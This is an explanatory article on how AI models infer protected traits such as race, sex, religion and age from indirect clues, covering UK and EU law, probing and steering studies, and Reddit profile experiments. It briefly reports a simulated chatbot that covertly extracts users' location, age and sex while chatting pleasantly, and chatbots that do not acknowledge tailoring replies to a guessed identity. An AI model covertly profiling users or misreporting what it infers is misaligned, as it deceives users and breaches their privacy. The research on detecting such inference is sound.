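# How AI Models Infer Protected Traits They Were Never Told, and What Follows in Law

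## What counts as a protected trait and what counts as inferring one

Attribute inference means predicting a person's trait from data that do not state it. For example, a shop might guess from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, or a social network might guess from someone's favourite bands how that person votes. Machine learning has made such guesses easier to make. It has also made them easy to miss, because a model built to rank job applications can infer an applicant's race or state of health while computing a score, even though its output includes neither.

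Two bodies of law bear on inferring protected traits. Discrimination law forbids employers, service providers and others to treat people worse because of certain traits. Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people, whether or not anyone ends up worse off. Their lists of traits differ.

### The two lists

Lawyers call the traits listed in discrimination law protected characteristics. Section 4 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* names nine: race, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The EU treaties list six, according to training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Article 21 of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2016) has a longer,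 open-ended list. It bans discrimination on "any ground such as" these and others, including language, property, birth, genetic features and political opinion.

The list of protected traits in EU data protection law is in Article 9 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing personal data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. These are the special categories of data, often called "sensitive data". The ban has ten exceptions, including explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public about themselves, and substantial public interest. In *Explaining special category data*, Rijo (2026)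 traces the idea to a 1981 Council of Europe convention and a 1995 EU directive, and stresses that the present list is closed, so information can be private or embarrassing and still fall outside it.

| Trait | Protected characteristic (UK, section 4) | Special category data (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
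| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Disability, pregnancy, gender reassignment | Yes | When the data concern health |
| Marriage and civil partnership | Yes | Not named, but may reveal sexual orientation |
| Health in general | Only as disability | Yes |
| Political opinions | Not named | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Genetic data | No | Yes |
| Biometric data | No | When the purpose is unique identification |

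Sex and age are the omissions from Article 9 that matter most in practice. A lender whose model infers that an applicant is a woman of sixty has inferred two protected characteristics but no special category data. The GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data still apply, but the Article 9 ban does not. If the lender offers her worse terms because of her sex, her complaint falls under discrimination law. Article 9 does cover an inference that someone belongs to a trade union, though section 4 does not list union membership as a protected characteristic.

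For the rows in the middle of the table, classification depends on what a particular piece of data discloses. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* that disability, pregnancy and gender reassignment may count as special category data so far as they concern a person's health. A record of a civil partnership may also count, because until recently only same-sex couples could enter one. Classification therefore depends largely on the word "revealing" in Article 9, which the EU Court of Justice, as Rijo notes, has read to include data that disclose a trait only indirectly.

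The lists overlap because the data rule partly serves the purpose of the discrimination rule. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law (2025)* points out that a ban on processing data about ethnic origin or sexual orientation helps to stop organisations from deciding on that basis. The ban can also make bias harder to detect, because an organisation usually needs to know which people have a trait to check its system for bias. According to the ICO, testing for bias by ethnic origin involves special category data but testing for bias by age does not, so the law makes it easier to look for age bias than for race bias.

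### Signal, encoded, stated, used

When people say that a model "knows" someone's religion, they could be describing any of four situations. One of the ICO's examples helps to separate them. A company scores CVs with a model that has no field for religion. But the CVs list previous jobs and qualifications, which carry information about religion in a labour market that has historically shut some religious groups out of certain professions.

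A *signal* is something in the input that is statistically associated with the trait. The association exists in the population before anyone builds a model. A *proxy* is an input that looks neutral but stands in for a protected characteristic, alone or combined with other inputs. A postcode is the standard example of a proxy for race.

A trait is *encoded* when someone can read it off the model's internal activity. Inside the model, each CV becomes a long series of numbers. A researcher can collect those numbers for applicants whose religion she already knows, train a small classifier (a probe) on them, and test whether it predicts the religion of applicants who were not in its training data. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

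A trait is *stated* when it appears in the output, as when a chatbot replies that the writer of a letter is probably Catholic. The statement may be wrong. A model can also encode a trait without stating it, so a trait's absence from the output is weak evidence that the model has not encoded it.

The model *uses* a trait when changing only the encoded trait would change its output. This is the hardest of the four to establish. Experimenters usually run a paired-prompt test, changing only the identity cues in the input, such as the name at the top of the CV, and comparing the outputs. A difference shows that the cues mattered, though the model may have reacted to the name for some reason other than religion.

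A model can use a protected trait only if it encodes that trait, and it can encode the trait only if there is a signal for it. But a signal may be present without being encoded, and a trait may be encoded without being used. The awkward case for the law is a model that uses a trait without stating it. The ICO warns that a model may infer special category data as an intermediate step towards a conclusion about something else, and that an organisation may be unable to tell this from the inputs and outputs.

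People can also suffer for a trait that the model does not use. Suppose that in some sector women more often work part-time, and that a model recommends redundancies partly by working hours. The model might reconstruct each worker's sex from her hours and other details and mark women down. Or it might simply mark down short hours, with no trace of sex anywhere inside it. Women lose their jobs more often in both cases, and the list of dismissals alone would not tell an investigator which had happened. (Writers on proxy discrimination disagree about which of these deserves the name.)

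### How good is a guess?

Researchers report the quality of these guesses in several ways, and the figures are not interchangeable.

*Accuracy* is the share of all guesses that are right. *Top-k accuracy* is the share of cases in which the true answer is among the model's k best candidates, so a top-3 accuracy of 90% for a person's home city means that the right city was among the model's top three in 90% of cases. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive guesses that are correct, and recall, the share of people with the trait whom the model finds. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and stays low if either one is low. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC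 of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Accuracy misleads most when a trait is rare. Take a trait that one person in a hundred has, and a model that is right 90% of the time, both about people who have the trait and about people who do not. Run it on 10,000 people:

- Of the 100 who have the trait, the model flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 who do not, it wrongly flags 990.
- It flags 1,080 people in all, and 90 of them, about 8%, have the trait.

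So more than nine in ten positive guesses are wrong, even though the reported 90% accuracy is correct. The F1 score is about 0.15. A model that answered "no" for everyone would be 99% accurate but would identify no one who has the trait.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which Scientific American's *Viagra ads and NSA watch lists* applies to targeted advertising. If *p* is the share of people with the trait, *s* the share of those people whom the model flags, and *c* the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone, then

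precision = *s p* ÷ [*s p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

When *s* and *c* are both 90%, half of the positive guesses are wrong for a trait that one person in ten has, and most are wrong for any rarer trait. A person's race or sex is usually shared by at least one person in ten, but many religions, illnesses and sexual orientations are rarer.

In the ICO's view, an organisation that profiles people in order to infer special category data is handling special category data even if its inferences are wrong.

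### Two early cases

Attempts to guess the demographics of anonymous web users go back at least to the late 1990s, but the subject became famous through a story about the American retailer Target. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times* article, described how Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, started from the company's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates, and looked at how their shopping had changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and more supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first twenty weeks. Pole used about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. He then ran the model on every regular female shopper in Target's database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

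In the best-known part of Duhigg's account, a man walked into a Target near Minneapolis, angry that his daughter, who was still at school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. A few days later he apologised to the manager, because his daughter was pregnant. Duhigg's only source for this is an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target said almost all the statements in a summary of the reporting were inaccurate, but would not identify which ones.

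There are good reasons to doubt that the model found the girl. In *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, Piatetsky (2014) reports that Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak at a conference in 2010 and later introduced Duhigg to him, thought it very unlikely. By Duhigg's own account, Target began hiding baby offers among unrelated ones, such as lawn mowers and wine glasses, so that nobody would feel spied on, and a disguised mailing should not have alarmed a father. In *Big Data*, Harford (2014) quotes the data analyst Kaiser Fung on the "huge false positive issue", meaning that the women who got the coupons and were not pregnant never made the news. Fung also suggested that Target included the lawn mowers because it knew many of its guesses were wrong. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant* (AI Incident Database, 2020) adds that coupons sent at random would sometimes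 reach a pregnant teenager too.

The story has gained details in retelling. Even Harford, who is sceptical of it, writes that Target had analysed the girl's purchases of unscented wipes and magnesium supplements, but Duhigg's article contains nothing about what she bought. The evidence for the pregnancy model itself is stronger, since Pole described the project in his 2010 talk and again to Duhigg. Nobody outside Target has a figure for how often the model was right.

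In the second case, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Likes record the pages, bands, films and brands that a user has endorsed. The researchers reduced the table of users and Likes to 100 summary dimensions, fed these into a simple regression, and tested the predictions on users left out of the fitting. They labelled users' ethnicity by looking at profile pictures, and their sexual orientation from the profile field where users say whom they are interested in.

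The AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for men from women, 0.88 for gay from straight men, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and 0.82 for Christians from Muslims. It was lower for telling gay from straight women, at 0.75, and for predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21, at 0.60.

The paper's abstract describes these results as correct discrimination in "95% of cases", and readers have since taken that to mean 95% accuracy. Solove (2026), for example, writes in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that the researchers could correctly identify people's race 95% of the time. The figure measures how often the model correctly sorts a pair of people, one from each group, which is easier than labelling one stranger. The gap between the two tasks is widest for rare traits. Kosinski and colleagues labelled 4.3% of the men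 as homosexual. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, a model with an AUC of 0.88 can correctly classify about 80% of gay men and about 80% of straight men. Among 10,000 men, it would correctly label 344 as gay and wrongly label 1,914 as gay, so only about 15% of the men it labelled gay would be. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions, even incorrect ones, could threaten a person's freedom or life.

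The study did show that a model can predict a trait without anything the person would recognise as a disclosure. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The predictions relied on popular Likes such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives", each only moderately informative. Even one Like, picked at random, was enough to predict some traits better than chance, and each further Like improved accuracy by a little less than the one before.

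## How weak clues add up to a trait inside a model

Most Facebook Likes are weak clues to a user's traits. One weak clue barely changes the estimate for a particular person, but many together can change it a great deal.

### Combining clues

Weak clues are easiest to combine using odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If 10% of people have a trait, the odds that a random person has it are 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.111. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* ÷ (1 + *o*).

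A clue's likelihood ratio is its frequency among people who have the trait divided by its frequency among people who do not. Suppose that 30% of people with the trait listen to a certain radio programme, and 20% of everyone else does. The ratio is 1.5. By Bayes' theorem, learning that someone listens to the programme multiplies the odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Clues are independent when, within each group, people who show one clue are no more or less likely to show the others. The ratios of independent clues multiply.

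| Independent clues, each with a ratio of 1.5 | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.167 | 14% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.844 | 46% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 6.41 | 86.5% |

The table assumes a person who shows every clue, and few people do. A missing clue is also evidence. In the radio example, 70% of people with the trait and 80% of the rest do not listen, so not listening multiplies the odds by 0.875. With ten clues of this kind, someone who has the trait will on average show three and lack seven. That multiplies the odds by 1.5³ × 0.875⁷, or about 1.33, and raises the estimate only from 10% to 13%. A model would have to check about 144 such clues for its estimate to reach 86.5% for a typical person with the trait. Its estimate for a typical person without the trait would by then be well below 1%, though individual estimates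 would vary widely around both figures. The result therefore depends heavily on how much data the model has. A shopping history or a year of chat messages contains hundreds of small choices, far more than a two-line email.

Overlapping clues provide less evidence than independent ones. Someone who mentions a choir rehearsal, a hymn and an organ recital has probably given one clue three times. The correct ratio for the second clue is its frequency among people with the trait *who already show the first*, divided by its frequency among people without the trait who already show the first. If, in the ten-clue case, the first clue keeps its ratio of 1.5 and overlap cuts the other nine to 1.1 each, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 × 1.1⁹, or about 3.5. The probability is then 28%, roughly what three independent clues give. A model that ignored the overlap would estimate the probability at 86.5% for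 people of whom only 28% have the trait.

A model does not have to do this sum explicitly. Kosinski and colleagues condensed Likes into summary dimensions, and the regression they fitted adds up a weight for each one. Adding weights is equivalent to multiplying ratios, and fitting the weights to examples partly corrects for overlap between clues. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. A writer's age, religion or nationality affects which words come next, so training favours internal quantities that track these traits.

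In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed Australians' traits from the web advertisements they had seen. It correctly identified a person's preferred party in 32% of single sessions, and for 41.6% of people when given their whole ad history. The gain is approximate because the first figure counts sessions and the second counts people. The F1 score for party was about 26% even with the whole history, which suggests the model did badly on the less popular parties.

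### The most that any model could infer

If 1,000 people send the message "Running late, start without me" and 100 of them have the trait, the best estimate any model can make from that message alone is a 10% chance that a given sender has it.

The general result is the data-processing inequality, from information theory. Call the trait *T*, the input *X* and the model's internal activity *H*. Because the model computes *H* from *X*,

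I(*T*; *H*) ≤ I(*T*; *X*),

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about the trait but cannot add any. Training does not get round this. It teaches the model which clues go with which traits (in effect, the likelihood ratios), but the clues about this particular person have to come from the input. Some short inputs are rich all the same. A full name may be enough if the training text included a biography of its owner.

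Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the inequality into a number. The measure is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a predictor accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The ceiling is the highest R² that anyone could reach from the full input:

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *X*)] ÷ Var(*T*).

The fraction is the variation in *T* that remains, on average, among cases with identical inputs, divided by the total variation.

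A low score can therefore come from poor input rather than a poor model. Garg trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to combine the results of several noisy studies, a task for which the highest achievable score is known. When Garg tested them on data with more sampling noise, the R² for predicting a hidden quantity from the models' internal activity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The models recovered about four-fifths of the available information in both cases.

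A more capable model can therefore guess a protected trait more accurately, but only up to the ceiling set by its input. A longer input raises that ceiling or leaves it unchanged, since an ideal reader could ignore the extra material. Real models do not always benefit from longer input. In a 2025 experiment described below, one model's internal record of a user's age faded over six rounds of chat, even though the user had stated it at the start.

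Inputs are getting longer, and a model with a larger context window can process more text at once, which may let it combine clues scattered across many posts (*On the Privacy of LLMs*, 2026). Memory features also carry clues from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT the opinions of two personas on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination without naming a political party. ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when they repeated the bare statements up to ten times, but after eight messages of discussion it saved a paragraph on the user's support for abortion rights. In fresh conversations on other subjects, its answers to the persona with Republican views mentioned "economy" and "local" more, and its answers to the persona with Democratic views mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. The study is small,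 with two personas and eight questions, but it shows how a remark in one conversation can remain part of the input in later ones.

### Reading a trait off a model's activity

Researchers look for an encoded trait with a probe. At a given layer of the network, the model's activity is a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. A linear probe gives each possible answer *c* (say, each age group) a score,

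score(*c*) = *w*(*c*) · *h* + *b*(*c*),

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe is itself a device for adding up weak clues, spread this time across the model's units.

A high score on new examples can still mislead. A flexible probe can learn the task by itself, so a common control is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it does. Probes can also be surprisingly accurate on networks with random, untrained weights. And the answer may be in the text itself, where a much simpler tool would find it. Garg accounts for this by calculating a *floor*, the score that simple features of the input reach without access to the model. Only the gap between this floor and the ceiling can show that the model has inferred something.

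A model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves illustrates how clues add up. Discs change colour during the game, so the list doesn't show the state of the board, and a player has to compute it. Garg's baseline took account of who had placed each disc but not of the colour changes. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", it was right about 81% of squares, while a linear probe was right about 99%, so the model had computed the changes. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", the baseline was right about 80% and the linear probe only 74%, which is no evidence that the model had computed them.

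Work on chatbots' internal "user models" began with observations such as one in slides by the computer scientist Viegas (2024), in which a chatbot's behaviour appeared to "flip" once someone mentioned a dress. The system may have been keeping a record of the user's gender. In 2024, Viegas and colleagues built TalkTuner, a prototype that used probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta. A dashboard displayed the estimates and let users change them.

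The probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Garg has since shown that a classifier that counts words and short phrases in the same conversations reaches 92% to 98% with no access to the chatbot, and that all the published probes for reading the traits fall within its margin of error. Language models had written the conversations while playing users of each type, and the role-play made the traits explicit. In Garg's view, the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its user. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) replaces the probe with a second model trained to answer questions about the user from the first model's activity. This second model can answer questions about traits that were not in its training, but the clues can be obvious here too. For one question about gender, the concepts it brought up included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

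To avoid this trap, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes only on bare introductions, in which a simulated user either stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic group or gave no information. After each introduction they inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" (or the other trait in question) and recorded the model's activity. By the middle layers of all three models, the probes classified every introduction correctly, which is unsurprising when the user has stated the trait. The researchers then ran the probes on 14,000 templated conversations in which users asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics matched stereotypes of a group and others were neutral.

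With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6% and zero. Stereotypes could outweigh the identity a user had stated. For several groups, the probe on Gemma picked the stereotyped identity in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24% to 39%.

This is better evidence than TalkTuner's because the probes' training data contained no stereotypes, yet talk of miso soup still moved the model's activity towards the pattern that "I am Asian" produces. There are still two reasons for caution. The inserted sentence prompts a guess, so the model may not have formed one without it. The simulated users also had no actual race, so the figures measure the strength of a stereotype, not the accuracy of an inference. That strength is in effect a likelihood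 ratio learned from text, and the ratio for miso soup may be much weaker in the actual population.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a model's guess about a user's gender to individual neurons, the units of the network. Their prompts to Llama 3.1 8B gave one fact about the user, such as a habit of lifting heavy weights, and asked for a Wikipedia-style information box. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to the gender field, so the model had to guess the next word. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by its estimated influence on that word. One neuron in layer 24 scored higher on every prompt in the male class than on any other prompt, an AUC of 1. The best neuron for the female class had an AUC of about 0.90.

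Arora and colleagues call this dataset "relatively contrived", and for gender they estimated the neurons' influence without altering them. For a question about state capitals they did alter neurons, and adjusting one was enough to switch most answers from the capital to the name of the state. They also report that the guesses about users had no fixed position in the text. Most probes read the activity at one chosen position, so a probe that finds no sign of a trait may have missed it elsewhere.

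Real conversations produce much weaker readings. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probed Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two collections of real chats whose participants had reported their own traits. In the later layers, most probes did slightly better than chance and slightly better than always naming the largest group. The best F1 scores were around 40% when the probe had to choose among all the groups, and around 70% when it chose between two groups of equal size. English proficiency was the easiest trait to read. The probes used only the last position in the text, so the scores may understate what the models encode. But even a better probe probably couldn't infer much from a short chat about, say, holiday plans.

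### Why encoding is not use

A probe can detect information that the model's later layers ignore. A chatbot that reads a message mentioning Ramadan will keep some trace of the word, because the conversation may return to it. A probe could use that trace to infer the user's likely religion. If the user then asks how long to boil an egg, their religion may have no effect on the reply.

The usual test for use is steering, in which researchers take the probe's weights for a chosen group, multiply them by a factor *N* and add the result to the activity at some of the layers:

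*h*′ = *h* + *N* × *w*(*c*).

TalkTuner introduced this form of steering for users' traits, and Neplenbroek and colleagues adopted it in 2025. When a user had stated an identity and then talked about hobbies stereotypical of another group, the researchers steered the models back towards the stated identity. The stated group then became the most likely completion of the inserted sentence in more than 77% of conversations, and the models mentioned it more often in their replies. As *N* grew, they mentioned it more and more, until the reply consisted only of the group's name.

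They then tried the reverse with users who had stated nothing, steering the models towards the probe's "no information" answer. For some traits, this made the stereotyped group a less likely completion. But when users asked for advice or stories that touched on their background, the models named the stereotyped group more often. This suggests that the models don't simply use the quantity the probe picks out when they write a story.

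Successful steering shows only that the model responds when someone pushes its activity in a certain direction, perhaps much harder than any real conversation would. The same push may also shift things that go along with the trait, such as tone or presumed interests. The opposite test is to delete the encoded trait, which researchers also do to block inference.

Without intervening on a model's internal representation of a trait, it is easy to mistake another effect for the model's use of that trait. In their 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues followed each real conversation with questions such as what starting salary to ask for, then compared Gemma's answers for pairs of users. The topic of the conversation mattered far more than the users' demographic group. When two users had discussed the same topic, the recommended salaries differed by $1,483 on average if the users belonged to the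 same group and by $1,508 if they did not. When the topics differed, the gaps were $1,677 and $1,681. Chats about job hunting led to lower recommendations, and younger people are more likely to chat about job hunting, so younger users were recommended slightly lower salaries on average. As with the redundancies based on working hours, a model could produce that gap without encoding age.

Asking the chatbot does not reliably show whether it has inferred a trait either. In the 2025 experiment, when asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of conversations. Yet at that point the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian almost every time. When a user who had talked about stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

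Developers have good reasons to train models not to label people, but a model trained this way may decline to name a trait it has inferred. Even after users had stated an age group, Gemma named none in about 56% of its answers to questions where age was relevant, so the omission does not show that the information has gone. Earlier research cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues found that chatbots do not acknowledge tailoring answers to a guessed identity when users ask. A chatbot's statement that it does not know a user's religion is therefore weak evidence that it has not inferred one. A confident answer is not much better evidence that the model had already inferred the trait, because the question itself may have prompted the guess.

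### Model size

There is little direct evidence on whether larger models encode protected traits more fully. Probing requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders have only when the developer publishes the weights. It also takes a lot of computing power, and for that reason Neplenbroek and colleagues probed only the two smallest models in their 2026 study. Those two models came from different companies, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size.

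Garg reports two comparisons of models by size, neither about protected traits. Among the transformers trained to combine studies, the smallest, with 3,300 parameters (adjustable weights), did not reliably learn the hidden quantity. Its R² averaged 0.28, against 0.64 for the largest, with 794,000. In the second comparison, published probes for the locations of places in New York City had an R² of 0.22 for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 0.36 for the one with 70 billion. Counting short strings of letters in the place names gives 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37, so even the larger model's score may reflect only the names.

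The main reason to expect stronger models to encode more is therefore that a model below the ceiling has room to improve, and knowing better how clues go with traits should help. The gains should run out sooner on short inputs, which contain fewer clues. There is far more evidence about which traits models can state than about which they encode, because anyone can test the former by asking a model for a guess and comparing it with the truth.

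## What language models can tell about a writer

Researchers testing whether a model can guess a stranger's age or sex need to know the right answer, but people who post on public forums rarely give it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) worked out the answers themselves. Most later studies of language models follow this design, and some share its weaknesses.

### The Reddit profiles

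Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, posted from 2012 to early 2016 in 381 subreddits (topic forums) likely to contain personal details. To avoid sharing such data with outside contractors, they read the profiles themselves and recorded whatever they could infer about eight attributes. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard the inference was. They could see which subreddit each comment came from, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. The work took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. The main test used the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about.

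The models had less information. A fixed prompt gave a model all of one person's comments, without the subreddit names, and asked for three ranked guesses at each attribute. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses matched in 95.2%. In one illustration, a commuter complains of getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. Larger models did better. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

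Staab and colleagues estimated that a model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240th of the time. The labellers needed about 13 minutes per profile. At that rate, 10,000 profiles would take them more than 2,000 hours, and the model about nine hours.

| Attribute | Labels collected | GPT-4, first guess | Protected characteristic (UK)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 311 | 97.8% | Yes |
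| Location | 251 | 86.2% | No |
| Relationship status | 168 | 91.5% | Marriage and civil partnership only |
| Age | 149 | 78.3% | Yes |
| Education | 123 | 67.8% | No |
| Occupation | 79 | 71.6% | No |
| Income | 53 | 62.5% | No |
| Place of birth | 50 | 92.7% | Not itself, but evidence of national origin, which counts as race |

None of the eight attributes is on the Article 9 list of special category data. Location, education, occupation and income are private but not protected, though each can be a proxy for a protected trait. Sex makes up about a quarter of the labels and has the highest score, which raises the overall accuracy figure. If every attribute counted equally, GPT-4's accuracy would be 81%.

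### What the 85% measures

Because people made the labels by reading the same comments, the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. If both mistook a man's post about knitting for a woman's, GPT-4's answer would still count as correct.

The figure also leaves out the people about whom the labellers could tell nothing. The 520 profiles and eight attributes gave 4,160 possible labels, and the test used about a quarter of them. GPT-4's accuracy on the rest is unknown, but it would presumably have been much lower. Many of the labels in the test were also easy: the researchers gave 311 of the 1,184 the lowest hardness score, which mostly went to attributes that the text states more or less directly. At the highest hardness GPT-4 was still right 69.2% of the time, but there were only 23 such labels before the researchers dropped the uncertain ones.

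Another experiment simulated a chatbot that secretly tried to find out where users lived, their age and their sex while chatting pleasantly with them. GPT-4 played the chatbot, and other copies of GPT-4 played the users, under instructions not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. For sex the figure was 67.9%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

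Staab and colleagues never released the Reddit profiles, because they contain personal data, so other researchers have needed substitutes. *SPARC* (2026) describes RedDust, a dataset of more than 300,000 Reddit users, with labels taken from phrases in which they disclose their age, gender, profession, hobbies or family status. Those labels are more accurate than a reader's guesses, but they cover only people who disclose such things.

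The most widely used substitute, SynthPAI, consists of about 7,800 Reddit-style comments that language models wrote in the roles of 300 invented users. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), which introduced it, reports that GPT-4's accuracy on each attribute comes within 12.5 percentage points of its score on the real profiles. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that a language model helped to label the comments, and that the invented users post less often and more briefly than real ones. A model may infer a trait more easily from comments that another model wrote in character than from those of a person who has the trait. SynthPAI also keeps the original eight attributes, so studies that rely on it do not test inference of race, religion, health or sexual orientation.

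### Writers who reported their own traits

Asking writers about their traits is more reliable than guessing them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The donors gave their age and country in a survey, and the crowdworking site that recruited them supplied their gender. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, removed every message in which it found users stating their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed the donors' traits from the remaining messages.

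The researchers scored the guesses by weighted F1, which averages each group's F1 score, weighted by group size. They compared the model with a rule that always names the largest group and with XGBoost, a conventional classifier trained on features of the text.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | XGBoost | Always the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
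| Age bracket (four) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the typical user, the first 5% of messages, the shortest stretch tested, was enough to guess gender and country correctly, and those guesses did not change later. Guessing age took far more messages, and the language model barely beat XGBoost at it.

An overall score can hide a group that the model always gets wrong. Llama identified none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over, but this barely lowered its overall score because there were so few of them. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, and 53% of the Pakistanis. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found that it repeatedly associated technical questions with men, fluent English with Americans, and up-to-date interests with young people. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its guesses, but its errors match what these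 stereotypes would produce.

The country score partly reflects the language people wrote in. The filter removed statements such as "As an Indian" but did not translate the histories, and most of the Brazilians could be identified because they wrote in Portuguese. Any disclosure the filter missed would also count as an inference. The donors were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, so the scores may not carry over to other users.

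*When Ads Become Profiles*, the Australian study of advertisements, used no writing by its subjects. A browser plugin copied the 435,314 Facebook ads that 891 volunteers saw between 2021 and 2023, and the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about themselves. In UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), the lead author, Baiyu Chen, explains that the method works because advertising systems choose ads using the profiles they have inferred, so the pattern of ads carries traces of those profiles. Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by political belief, religion, sexual orientation or interest in health causes in 2022, but its software still decides who sees which ad.

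Given each volunteer's whole ad history, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed gender correctly for about 76% of them. It placed 41% in the correct one of seven age brackets, with an average error of less than one bracket. It chose the correct income bracket out of twelve for 9%, which is close to chance. The gender result is weaker than it looks, because always guessing the more common gender in the sample would have been right about 64% of the time. The researchers' baseline always guessed the more common gender in the Australian census and was right for only 36% of volunteers, so the other gender must have made up about 64% of the sample.

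### Small classifiers and intermediate states

A small model can detect weak signals of this kind. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used a collection of Reddit comments whose writers had reported their own gender, age, country and personality type. A small language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and two simple methods, logistic regression and decision trees, learned to predict the traits from those numbers. The final runs covered more than a million comments.

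Agarwalla and Sayer measured "lift", the classifier's F1, averaged equally over the groups, minus the F1 of always naming the larger group. Lift averaged 0.254 for being female, 0.248 for being American and 0.242 for being under 25. For the four personality traits it was between 0.20 and 0.23. These figures make the classifiers look better than they were. When two groups are the same size, always naming one of them scores an F1 of 0.33, while tossing a coin scores 0.5. A lift of 0.25 then means an F1 of about 0.58, only a little better than the coin. Agarwalla and Sayer had also searched beforehand for the most promising combinations of subreddit and trait, so their averages are higher than a random choice of subreddits would give. Some comments stated the trait outright, such as "I'm a single male".

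They did measure a small but real signal in ordinary comments. Their further claim, that larger models may be better at inferring such traits and that chatbots may do so without saying so, is conjecture. They tested no chatbot, and the probe studies bear on that question more directly. Their paper also describes personality type as legally protected, but it is on neither the British list nor the Article 9 list.

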